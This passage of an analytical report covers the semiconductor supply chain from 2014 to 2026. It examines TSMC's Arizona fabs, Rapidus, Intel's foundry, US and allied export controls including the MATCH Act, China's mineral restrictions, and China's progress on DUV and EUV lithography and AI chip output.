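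Making chips abroad costs TSMC more than making them in Taiwan. On its July call, the company forecast that overseas fabs would lower its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and by 3 to 4 points later. In 2025 the effect was smaller than expected, at 1 to 2 points, according to a transcript from Fintool (2025). TSMC does not say how much more each wafer costs to make overseas. If overseas fabs supplied a tenth of its sales at the same prices, a loss of 2.5 points would mean that their costs were about 1.8 times those in Taiwan. Those costs would include the heavy early depreciation of new machines, so the gap should narrow as the machines age.

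TSMC has reproduced its process and yield in Arizona, but it still relies on imports for most of the rest of the supply chain. *TSMC Arizona*, an encyclopedia article, lists ASML, ASM and Tokyo Electron among the equipment suppliers, alongside the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Linde and Air Liquide supply gases on site. TSMC only began early construction work on its first advanced packaging plant in Arizona in 2026, so AI processors made in the state have had to go to Taiwan for packaging. New processes still come from Taiwan, where TSMC is building 13 more leading-edge and packaging plants.

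City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona* projects that the state will have about 30 percent of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and below once the fabs announced so far are complete, and describes them as an "independent" cluster. The cluster could keep making wafers for a while if Taiwan were cut off, but it would depend on foreign machines and spare parts, and would have trouble moving to the next node without Taiwan's engineers. Arizona shows that an experienced company can make leading-edge chips in a new country within about five years, but it provides little evidence about whether a different company could do so.

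### Rapidus in Japan

Rapidus is closer to a true newcomer. Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota and Sony, founded it in 2022 to make 2-nm chips in Hokkaido, although Japan's chipmakers had stopped developing new logic processes at around 40 nm. By 2025 the government had committed about ¥1.7 trillion ($12 billion), and Rapidus expected to need about ¥5 trillion in all. Its founders had invested only ¥7.3 billion, so taxpayers carried nearly all the early risk.

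The company licensed its 2-nm transistor from IBM and sent engineers to learn the process at IBM's laboratory in Albany, New York. It received its first EUV machine in December 2024, started a pilot line in April 2025 and showed working transistors that July. This speed suggests that money and access to partners can shorten the first stage considerably.

Making a working transistor is much easier than making chips at a good yield. Rapidus plans to begin volume production in 2027, so it has no commercial output yet by which to judge its yield or costs. IBM, which gave up its own fabs in the 2010s, could teach Rapidus a laboratory process but not how to run one at high volume. Rapidus also starts with almost no cumulative output to learn from. It plans to process wafers one at a time and collect more data from each, which would speed up learning if it works.

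Rapidus benefits from being near Japanese suppliers of materials and tools. Japan had these suppliers even in the years when none of its firms could make a leading-edge processor, which shows that a country can control many chokepoints without having a whole supply chain. Rapidus still had to import its lithography machines and its basic manufacturing process.

### Intel's foundry business

In 2021 Intel set out to become a large foundry for other firms. It has decades of experience, its own research and early access to new tools, but it has had trouble winning customers. The US government awarded it $7.9 billion under the CHIPS Act in November 2024. In August 2025 the government converted the unpaid part of that award, along with money from a defence programme, into a stake of about 10 percent in the company.

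Intel had hoped to have its 2-nm-class process, 18A, ready in 2024, and the process reached volume production in Arizona in 2025. Late that year, Intel's finance chief said yields were good enough to supply its products but too low for the profit margins it wanted. Two planned fabs in Ohio slipped from 2025 to the early 2030s. The foundry division lost $13.4 billion in 2024 on sales of $17.5 billion, nearly all of them to Intel's own product divisions. Intel also buys some of what it cannot yet make competitively. Its Panther Lake processors combine a die made on 18A with others from TSMC.

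Few outside customers would commit to Intel before seeing good yields, and without their orders Intel had fewer wafers to learn from. Government money could keep the fabs running but could not give Intel a record of delivering other firms' chips on time. Customers' interest may be growing because TSMC is short of capacity. On TSMC's July 2026 call, an analyst said that several US companies were talking to Intel and Samsung. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, replied that money and government support were welcome but that technology, manufacturing and customer trust mattered most. He has an interest in telling investors this, but Intel's results so far support him.

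### The cost of self-sufficiency

In *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (2021), the Semiconductor Industry Association and BCG estimated what it would cost for every major region to build enough capacity to meet its own chip demand at every step of the supply chain. The world would need at least $1 trillion of extra investment, including $350 billion to $420 billion in the United States, and chips would cost 35 to 65 percent more.

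These figures are probably too low now. TSMC's plans for Arizona already amount to between 63 and 76 percent of the US estimate, and they cover only one company's fabs and packaging plants. The estimate also assumes that each region can obtain the technology to fill its factories, which is the hardest part. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, predicted in 2021 that the United States could spend hundreds of billions of dollars and still have an incomplete supply chain, according to Nikkei Asia. Saif Khan likewise thought that no country, including the United States, could easily move the whole chain within its borders.

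Some analysts think a large enough country could copy the supply chain. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that China is the only country with a credible path to a high degree of self-sufficiency across the AI supply chain. Its protected home market provides demand, and its factories provide scale. The learning curve partly supports this argument. A government can make domestic firms buy inferior local chips, which funds the practice its chipmakers need to improve, and it can hire engineers from abroad to speed up their learning. It may also be willing to pay 65 percent more for a secure supply.

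An entrant catches up slowly, however, because the leader keeps producing too. If an entrant with a tenth of the leader's cumulative output quadruples its total while the leader doubles its own, the entrant's costs fall from 2.1 times the leader's to 1.7 times, assuming each learns only from its own output. A supplier in a protected market also faces less pressure from demanding customers to improve. Money and patience can overcome much of the entrant's disadvantage in yield and cost, but they help less with reproducing machines that depend on thousands of specialised suppliers.

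TSMC, Rapidus and Intel all bought their lithography machines from ASML, and Japanese and Korean memory makers had earlier bought tools from abroad. None of these cases shows how long it would take a country to do without foreign equipment. ASML could test its EUV machines in TSMC's fabs, where the other steps in chipmaking already worked. A country that has to develop the machines and the process together would have to test each while the other was still unproven.

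## 2018 to 2026: export controls on chipmaking equipment

China's chipmakers buy most of their advanced machines from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. Since 2018 the governments of those countries have blocked more and more of these sales through export controls, which are legal restrictions on selling or servicing goods, software or knowledge abroad. A government can impose these controls only where its law covers the seller, the product or something inside the product.

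### Jurisdiction and the foreign direct product rule

| Step or input | Governments that license the main suppliers |
|---|---|
| Design software | United States |
| EUV lithography | Netherlands |
| Immersion DUV lithography | Netherlands, Japan |
| Etching and deposition tools | United States, Japan |
| Resists, coating tools, EUV mask inspection | Japan |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | South Korea, United States |
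| Gallium, germanium, rare earths | China |

EU countries restrict exports of mostly the same goods, but each national government issues its own export licences, so ASML applies to the Dutch government.

US law reaches further than the table shows. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, can claim jurisdiction over a foreign-made product on two grounds. The first normally applies to goods going to China if controlled US parts make up more than 25 percent of their value. The second is the foreign direct product rule, which dates from 1959. It covers goods that a foreign firm makes directly from US technology or software, and goods from a plant whose essential equipment is a product of US technology. A chip from Taiwan may contain no US parts and still fall under the rule because a machine from Applied Materials deposited one of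 its films.

The rule would cover nearly every chip in the world if it applied to everything, so BIS writes separate versions for particular goods and buyers. Foreign firms obey because they need American suppliers, and BIS can cut them off. BIS can also impose fines. In 2023 the American company Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for shipping foreign-made disk drives to Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment.

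### From one EUV machine to three governments

China's largest foundry, SMIC, ordered an EUV machine from ASML in 2018, and the Dutch government at first approved the sale. US parts made up less than 25 percent of the machine's value, so American officials could not block the sale and lobbied the Dutch government instead. The Dutch let the licence lapse in 2019. Because only ASML makes EUV machines, this decision alone kept them out of China.

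In May 2019 the US used its own law against Huawei by putting the company on the Entity List, which names buyers that need a licence for US goods. TSMC could still make Huawei's chips, because they had little US content. In May 2020 BIS extended the direct product rule to chips that Huawei had designed, and in August to chips that others had designed but Huawei would use. TSMC, which had earned about 14 percent of its 2019 revenue from Huawei, stopped shipping to it that September. The US added SMIC to the Entity List in December.

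In October 2022 BIS extended its controls from individual companies to all advanced chipmaking in China. Chinese fabs could no longer buy US tools to make logic chips at 16 or 14 nm and below, DRAM at 18 nm and below, or flash memory with 128 layers or more. US citizens and residents also needed a licence to help such fabs, and American toolmakers withdrew their engineers within days. But BIS did not apply the direct product rule to Dutch and Japanese machines, so ASML and Tokyo Electron could keep selling whatever their own governments allowed.

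In January 2023 those governments agreed to align their rules. Japan began to require licences for 23 types of equipment in July, and the Netherlands for newer immersion DUV machines in September. Regulators separated ASML's immersion machines by overlay, the accuracy with which a machine lines up a new pattern with the one below. Multipatterning depends on overlay, and the machines could not be separated by resolution because they all have about the same aperture. The Dutch rule covered machines accurate to 1.5 nm or better. In October 2023 BIS also began to control machines accurate to 2.4 nm, if they contained any US part and were going to an advanced Chinese fab. A year later the Dutch government took over the licensing of those models from BIS.

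On 2 December 2024 BIS extended its controls to 24 more types of equipment, 140 more companies and, for the first time, HBM, including stacks that Korean firms make with US technology. It also applied the direct product rule to foreign-made tools, but exempted the Netherlands, Japan and other countries it trusted to run their own controls. Rules on tools changed less in 2025. The Dutch added some measuring and inspection machines to their controls, and the US ended Samsung and SK hynix's standing permission to equip their fabs in China, requiring yearly approvals instead.

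China used the delays to buy more equipment, and its share of ASML's sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in 2023 and 36 percent in 2024. These figures overstate how much the controls let through, because other customers were ordering less and many of the machines went to fabs that make older kinds of chips. Still, IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Chinese firms bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and that more than 300 are now thought to be running in China. Some of them produce Huawei's Ascend AI processors using multipatterning.

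### China's controls on minerals

China responded in August 2023 by requiring licences to export gallium, used in radio chips and LEDs, and germanium, used in infrared lenses and optical fibre. Recorded exports of both fell to zero that month and recovered only partly as China granted licences. On 3 December 2024, one day after the new US rules, China banned exports of both metals to the United States.

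Rare earths gave China more leverage. In April 2025, in response to US tariffs, it began to require export licences for seven of these metals and for the magnets that contain them. By May its magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year before. Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week, and Suzuki stopped making its Swift in Japan. *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026) points out that European companies suffered too, although the dispute was between China and the United States. In late May the US told makers of chip-design software to stop selling to China. It lifted the order in July, after China agreed to approve more rare-earth exports.

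In September 2025 BIS extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms. In October China announced a rule that closely copied the US approach to foreign-made goods, requiring a Chinese licence for those in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value. The two governments then suspended both rules for a year.

Cutting off minerals can stop a factory within weeks, while a ban on new chipmaking tools leaves every installed machine running. Mineral controls therefore give more leverage in a short dispute. Over a decade, tool controls probably give more, because other countries can build refineries much sooner than China can build an equivalent of ASML.

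### The MATCH Act

Members of both US parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026 to close the gap between American and allied controls. The first of its two main parts bans sales of the hardest-to-replace equipment to anyone in China, whatever chips the buyer makes. The original version covered immersion DUV machines and tools that etch at very low temperatures, but Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that an amendment dropped the blanket ban on the etching tools. The second part covers a much wider range of goods, as well as servicing, but only at certain fabs. These include every fab run by SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, according to a summary from the lead sponsor's office, *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive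 Chipmaking Equipment*.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), the text as introduced, sets out what happens to allies:

1. Within 60 days of enactment, US agencies list the equipment and fabs that the law covers. They also start negotiating with allied governments at once.
2. By day 150, they must either certify that every allied supplier country has matched the US controls or name those that have not.
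3. They can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking verifiable steps towards matching controls.
4. For any country that still falls short, BIS must impose the controls itself.

If the president signed the bill on 20 December, the deadline would fall on 19 May 2027, or 17 August with the extension. BIS could lift the controls for an ally that complied and would have to restore them if the ally later weakened its rules. The law would expire after five years.

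Dutch firms could hardly avoid the fourth step by using fewer American parts. The text covers foreign products with any controlled US content, and products containing chips presumably designed or made with US technology. Nearly every modern machine contains such a chip. BIS could also restrict the use of components already under US jurisdiction, such as the light sources that ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes in San Diego. A company that defied the rules could lose access to US technology, be fined or have assets seized, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*.

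Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that lawmakers moved in July to attach the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Reiners writes that the MATCH Act still looked unlikely to become law until November, when revelations about Nvidia chips smuggled to China through Singapore strengthened its supporters.

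The bill was not yet law as of 6 December 2026. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, House and Senate leaders had agreed to add it to the defence bill, and on 3 December Tim Scott, the Senate Banking chairman, gave the last consent they needed. A vote was expected in mid-December, with almost no chance of defeat while the two bills stayed together, according to Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026), a Dutch news agency story.

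Negotiators had softened the provision on servicing. April's text required BIS to refuse all requests to service machines at the listed fabs, but Faisal reports that the compromise would instead require companies such as ASML to get US permission. Servicing matters most for the 300 or so DUV machines already in China, which a sales ban does not affect. If a fifth of them went out of use each year for lack of parts and repairs, about 100 would be left after five years (300 × 0.8⁵). Under the compromise, whether China loses machines this way would depend largely on the president.

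### The allies' objections

Dutch prime minister Rob Jetten called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" on 27 November and said he would raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami, according to Faisal's *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (2026). In Paris on 2 December, he called it "extremely unwise" and "extra-jurisdictional", according to Reuters' *Dutch PM calls proposed US curbs on chipmaking exports to China* (2026).

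The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, took the same position after a meeting of trade ministers on 30 November. "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed," he said, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch. Germany has its own firms to protect, Zeiss and Trumpf, which supply ASML. Zeiss warned of disruption to supply chains. If the bill passes, the Dutch government plans to ask Washington to exempt Dutch companies, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026).

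Šefčovič also said that Europe's controls work and that there is "no leakage", but the bill's supporters complain mainly about sales that are legal. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, objects that Dutch and Japanese law still lets Chinese chipmakers import hundreds of older DUV machines and use them for advanced chips.

### The cases for and against

Supporters of export controls want to control tools because one machine makes chips for many years. FDD Action, quoted by IO+, calls DUV "the single most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain". An immersion DUV machine that exposes 250 wafers an hour and runs 80 percent of the time would make about 1.75 million exposures a year. ASML estimates that a 7-nm wafer needs 34 exposures, so the machine could handle about 51,000 wafers a year. If each wafer holds sixty large dies and a third of them work, that is about a million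 working dies a year. The fab would also need hundreds of other machines, but it could not make these chips without lithography.

They also argue that a ban on the whole country is easier to enforce than restrictions on listed buyers. The office of Senator Ricketts (2026), the bill's lead sponsor in the Senate, says that listed firms use subsidiaries and front companies to get around the present rules. A machine weighing many tonnes is hard to hide, but an inspector may struggle to prove which chips it is used to make. The office also objects, partly on commercial grounds, that allied companies sell and service tools that American companies are not allowed to.

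Opponents reply that a ban would push China to develop its own machines faster. According to IO+, Representative John Moolenaar, a co-sponsor, told a Dutch newspaper that China will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually drive ASML out anyway. If he is right, the ban costs ASML only a few years of sales. If ASML could otherwise have kept its Chinese customers for decades, the ban costs it far more and gives Chinese toolmakers a protected market. China's record since 2014 is the best evidence of which is more likely.

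The cost to Europe is easier to estimate. ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. IO+ estimates that ASML earns $1 billion to $1.5 billion from service there and that up to $9 billion in total sales is at risk. Chinese retaliation could add to the cost. According to IO+, China issued decrees this year that severely penalize foreign companies for breaking contracts because of another country's sanctions, so ASML might be unable to obey both Chinese law and the sanctions. *US bid to extend China tech curbs 'comes at allies' expense'* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, presents the dispute as a growing rift within the Western alliance over who pays for US policy.

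### What happens if a member leaves

Whether export controls on chipmaking equipment need a coalition depends on the product. The Netherlands could keep EUV machines from China on its own, and if it stopped doing so, no other government could take its place. American and Japanese firms compete in etching and deposition tools, so a US ban mostly shifts orders to Tokyo Electron unless Japan joins.

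Immersion DUV lies in between, and even a small supplier matters. ASML has recently sold about 130 immersion machines a year. If Nikon still had the 9 percent market share it held around 2021, it would sell about 13 a year. By the same calculation as before, those 13 could process around 670,000 wafers a year at 7 nm. If Japan chose to sell them to China, China would therefore have enough lithography for a large AI programme even if the Netherlands cut off most of the supply.

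No member has left since 2019, so the evidence comes from governments that joined late or matched only some of the controls. The Dutch and Japanese were slow to act, and Chinese fabs stocked up on equipment in the meantime. The United States has also been unreliable, because it has suspended controls in exchange for minerals. Dutch critics quoted by IO+ add that it let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. Allies have less reason to accept losses from controls that the United States may trade away.

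The MATCH Act would compel allies instead of seeking their consent, which can work as long as their firms depend on American technology. Reiners expects this kind of pressure to backfire by strengthening anti-American politicians in Europe. It would also give ASML a reason to buy fewer American components. ASML has an alternative source of DUV lasers, because the Japanese company Gigaphoton competes with Cymer. But the only light source for its EUV machines, which matter most to TSMC, Samsung and Intel, comes from San Diego.

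## 2014 to 2026: China's effort to build its own supply chain

China's government began its present effort in 2014, when it set up the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, to buy shares in chip companies. Foreign governments began to block China's purchases of chipmaking machines four years later.

### The Big Fund and Huawei's network

The Big Fund has raised money in three phases: about 139 billion yuan ($22 billion) in 2014, 204 billion ($29 billion) in 2019 and 344 billion ($47.5 billion) in 2024. Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, report that the government made most of its toolmaker investments through the second phase. The third is now moving towards lithography and design software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. Together, the three phases raised roughly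 what TSMC invests in 20 months at its current rate. Local governments, state banks and chipmakers pay for much of the rest of China's effort. Goldman Sachs forecasts that Chinese fabs will spend about $44 billion on equipment in 2026, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026).

Huawei coordinates much of the work. It turned to domestic suppliers when it lost access to TSMC in September 2020. The journal American Affairs describes a network of about 2,000 companies around it, with some 30 organisations working on advanced lithography. One of them, SiCarrier, grew out of Huawei in 2021 and showed about 30 machines at a trade fair in March 2025. Since the end of 2025, the government has also required fabs that add capacity to buy at least half their equipment from Chinese firms, which guarantees toolmakers a market.

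Despite these numbers, in March 2026 a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of the toolmaker Naura and the memory maker YMTC jointly called China's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak" and asked the government to consolidate it.

### What SMIC makes without EUV

SMIC started 14-nm production in 2019. In 2023 Huawei put a 7-nm SMIC processor in its Mate 60 Pro phone, and analysts who took it apart found features that pointed to SMIC's manufacturing, according to CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China’s Domestically Produced High-End Chip*. SMIC made the processor with DUV machines and multipatterning. It makes Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip with its newest process, N+3, which has about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*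 (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that multipatterning has taken China close to the 5-nm class, but that experts doubt further steps would be worthwhile because of larger dies, lower yields and longer manufacturing times.

SMIC does not publish its yields, so outsiders infer them from its customers' designs. Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two dies of about 665 mm² each. Its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400 mm². Venkat Somala of the research group Epoch AI, in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), thinks Huawei shrank the dies to raise the yield. Somala assumes, as an illustration, that 70 percent of SMIC's 137 mm² phone chips work. The simple yield model then gives:

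| | Dies per wafer | Yield | Working dies | Two-die chips per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 665 mm² (Ascend 910C) | about 80 | 18% | 14 | 7 |
| 400 mm² (Ascend 950) | about 143 | 35% | 50 | 25 |

A wafer of the smaller dies has about twice as much working silicon as a wafer of the larger ones, which explains why Huawei would accept a chip with weaker specifications than the one it replaces.

Estimates of volume are rough too. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. According to Rhodium Group, TSMC has more than 11 times as much capacity below 7 nm as SMIC and Huawei have at 7 nm. Even so, 50,000 wafers a month would be enough for 3.75 million Ascends a year if a quarter of the wafers were used for Ascends and each yielded 25 chips. Rhodium Group's estimates for 2027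 range from 1.2 million chips, if yields are poor and AI chips get a quarter of capacity, to more than 6 million, if half the dies work and AI chips get half of capacity.

TSMC, not SMIC, made the dies for some of the Ascends sold so far. According to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Huawei ordered them through a front company, and TSMC made nearly three million in 2023 and 2024 before the scheme came to light. Ascend sales in 2025 are therefore poor evidence of what SMIC can do.

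### China's share of AI chip output

Memory limits China's output of AI chips more than processor dies do. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the last months of 2024, before US controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the remaining stacks during 2026. China's main memory maker, CXMT, is only starting to make HBM in volume. It is two to three years behind the leaders in ordinary DRAM, though it has raised its share of world DRAM capacity from 10 to 16 percent since 2024.

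Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. It measures their processing power in units of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022:

| Chip | Memory | Number | In H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Chinese, slower than HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
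| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

The amounts for smuggled memory are the weakest part, because Somala inferred them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

Nvidia will produce the equivalent of about 23 million H100s in the same year, so Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of Chinese AI processing power, which puts the Chinese total at about 1.1 million H100s. Nvidia buys about 52 percent of the world's HBM, so if other foreign designers got as much processing power as Nvidia from each unit of memory, world output would be about 45 million H100s and China's share would be 2.4 percent. If those designers produced nothing, China's share would be 4.6 percent. A reasonable central estimate is about 3 percent.

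The market researcher DIGITIMES gives a much higher figure, about 13 percent, because it counts chips rather than processing power. It expects Chinese vendors to ship 2.1 million high-end accelerators in 2026. By Epoch AI's figures, the average Ascend has 0.6 times the processing power of an H100, while the average Nvidia chip has 3.9 times.

Much of China's 3 percent depends on foreign memory. Ascend chips with Chinese memory of any kind make up 1 to 2 percent of world output, and those with Chinese HBM make up less than half a percent. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers in 2028, down from 73 times in 2026, as CXMT expands. But by 2028 Nvidia's chips will also have nine times as much processing power per gigabyte of HBM as Huawei's, up from 2.7 times now. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would therefore still produce only about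 1 percent as much processing power as Nvidia in 2028 (1 ÷ (11 × 9)).

### Etching, deposition and photoresist

Chinese suppliers have advanced very unevenly from one step to the next. CSET calculated world market shares from sales data for 2024, and China's semiconductor industry association has published the domestic share of what Chinese fabs bought in 2025:

| | Chinese share of world sales, 2024 | Domestic share of Chinese purchases, 2025 |
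|---|---|---|
| Dry etching | 11% | over 40% |
| Deposition | 7% | over 40% |
| Measurement and inspection | – | 25% |
| Lithography | close to zero | 18% |
| All equipment | – | 35% |

The two columns are more consistent than they look, because China bought about 42 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment in 2024. If Chinese firms sold only at home, their 11 percent of world sales of etching tools would be about a quarter of the Chinese market. The association's figures may still overstate Chinese firms' share, since Rhodium Group puts the foreign share of the whole market at roughly three quarters. The 18 percent for lithography is probably a share of machines rather than of spending, and most of those machines are for packaging or old processes.

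Since mid-2024, the sales of China's five largest toolmakers have grown about 36 percent a year, while the five largest foreign suppliers' sales in China have shrunk about 3 percent a year. The Chinese toolmaker Naura, which sells nearly every kind of tool except lithography machines, overtook Tokyo Electron and KLA in sales to Chinese fabs in the last quarter of 2025. YMTC now gets more than half its tools from Chinese suppliers. Its flash memory stacks cells in many layers, so making it depends more on etching and deposition than on fine lithography.

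Multipatterning also relies on etching and deposition. In late 2023, SiCarrier patented a way to reach 5 nm with DUV machines by quadruple patterning, according to TrendForce. But Chinese firms are weaker in the most demanding tools, and had less than 1 percent of the market for atomic-layer deposition tools in 2024. TrendForce's *China Semicon Equipment* identifies the lack of close feedback between toolmakers and fabs as the main obstacle to using Chinese tools at advanced nodes.

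Photoresist is one of the largest gaps in China's supply chain, though it gets less attention than machines. According to the AI Futures Project, Chinese producers have less than 1 percent of the market for the resists that DUV machines need, and have barely begun research on EUV resists. Resist usually spoils within a year or so, which makes it hard to stockpile. A fab with Chinese lithography machines would still need regular deliveries of resist from Japan.

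### Immersion DUV machines from Shanghai

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) has been trying to build DUV lithography machines since 2002. In the early 2010s it sold about $50 million worth of one type, then dropped it for lack of interest. It built a prototype of a 90-nm machine in 2011, but fabs bought almost none of these machines. Its 28-nm immersion machine, announced in 2023, has never gone into a production line. In November 2026 SMEE said that more than 90 percent of the key components in its machines for wafer fabs were Chinese, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). A high domestic share matters little if the machines can't print fine enough features, and the machine for which SMEE won a government order in December 2025 has a resolution of 110 nm.

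Yuliangsheng, a younger company owned by SiCarrier, moved faster, and SMIC began testing its immersion machine in 2025. In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai was manufacturing immersion machines. *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times, identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. Two state-owned shareholders founded Aishengna in 2023 with 7 billion yuan, and it has absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. It plans to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, compared with about 130 a year from ASML.

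SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT will use the first machines to test whether the equipment works on a production line. According to Tom's Hardware, the machines can print 28-nm features in one exposure and could, in principle, reach 7 nm by multipatterning. Many of their critical parts come from Japan. Nobody has published their speed or overlay, and Reuters' source said the machines still needed testing and were far from matching ASML's.

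The machines' speed and overlay matter more than their number. By the earlier estimate, an ASML machine can process 51,000 wafers a year at 7 nm, so 20 equally good machines could process 85,000 a month, more than SMIC's entire advanced capacity. If they ran at half the speed for half as many hours, they could process 21,000 a month. If their overlay were too poor for multipatterning, they could process none at 7 nm. SMIC might still use them for a chip's coarser layers, which would free ASML machines for the finest ones.

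### EUV prototypes and light sources

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a government project in Shenzhen had finished an EUV prototype early that year. The prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor and produces EUV light, but it had not made a chip by the time of the report. Former ASML engineers helped build it, using parts from old ASML machines and the second-hand market. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and try to copy them. The government wants working chips from the machine by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic.

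Other groups are working on light sources. In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex showed one with an output of 15 watts and, it said, 90 percent Chinese components. The company thinks it needs three to five more years to commercialise it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. ASML's own development gives a scale for these results:

| Chinese result | Closest ASML result |
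|---|---|
| Langdao Silex: 15 watts | 10 watts in 2011, 50 watts in 2013 |
| Harbin Institute of Technology: about 100 watts | 100 watts in 2014 |
| Lin Nan's group: 3.4% of laser light converted to EUV | 2.5% in 2013, over 5% in 2015 |

ASML's 10-watt and 100-watt figures came from machines at customers' sites, while the Chinese figures come from laboratories. With optics as good as ASML's, a 15-watt source would take more than six minutes to expose one layer of one wafer.

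A machine that can produce light still has to print a pattern, make working chips, and keep making them at a profitable rate for months. ASML took 13 years to get from its first prototypes to that point.

Korean specialists, whose country's chipmakers know ASML's machines well, doubt that China will go through these stages quickly. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University told The Star (*China’s EUV goals not likely this decade*, 2026) that China could demonstrate an EUV machine once but is unlikely to develop one for volume manufacturing within the next decade. In Jo's *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026), he suggested that China publicises prototypes partly to persuade other governments that their controls are pointless. He compared Langdao Silex's result to one from the Korean company Esol, which has also built an EUV source and printed a pattern, but with little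 significance for commercial production. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University added that state-funded projects are under pressure to show results.

China has overstated its progress in lithography before. Jamestown Foundation's *MIIT Overhypes Lithography Breakthrough* found that the industry ministry exaggerated the importance of two DUV machines it had announced. But secrecy can also hide progress, and the Shenzhen project was secret until Reuters revealed it.

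### The June 2026 forecast

In June 2026 the AI Futures Project and a publication called The Substrate forecast when China would reach two milestones. The first is large-scale commercial use of Chinese immersion DUV machines capable of 7 nm. The second is large-scale commercial use of Chinese EUV machines capable of 5 nm or better. A prototype or a few working chips would not count.

The forecasters measured how long each development took ASML and the rest of the industry, and added that time to a starting date for China. They did this once for the technology as a whole and once for the most advanced Chinese machine, which they matched to an ASML model:

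| | Years taken elsewhere | Start in China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV, whole technology | 30 (1988–2018) | 2002, SMEE founded | 2032 |
| | 27 (1991–2018) | 2011, SMEE's first tool of this type | 2038 |
| DUV, best machine | 8 (2007–2015) | 2025, Yuliangsheng's prototype | 2033 |
| | 11 (2007–2018) | 2025 | 2036 |
| EUV, whole technology | 23 (1997–2020) | 2015, Made in China 2025 plan | 2038 |
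| | 23 (1997–2020) | 2021, serious development | 2044 |
| EUV, best machine | 12 (2008–2020) | 2025, Shenzhen prototype | 2037 |
| | 14 (2006–2020) | 2025 | 2039 |

The ranges are therefore 2032 to 2038 for DUV and 2037 to 2044 for EUV. They are starting points, not probability intervals, and the forecasters list reasons to adjust them. China can skip ASML's dead ends, such as using xenon as fuel for the light source. It can also steal designs, hire ASML's staff and pay for work that no private investor would fund. But it has no equivalent of Zeiss or Trumpf, and its fabs have less experience to share with a toolmaker.

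A weakness of the DUV forecast is that it partly reflects when chipmakers needed new machines, not just how long ASML took to develop them. ASML did not ship a 7-nm-capable machine in 2007 partly because no chipmaker had a 7-nm process to use it in. SMIC already has a 7-nm process, so Aishengna only has to match a machine that ASML shipped in 2015. This makes the early end of the DUV range more likely than the late end. The EUV forecast hardly has this weakness, because chipmakers wanted EUV machines many years before ASML could make them work.

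### Whether the July news contradicts the forecast

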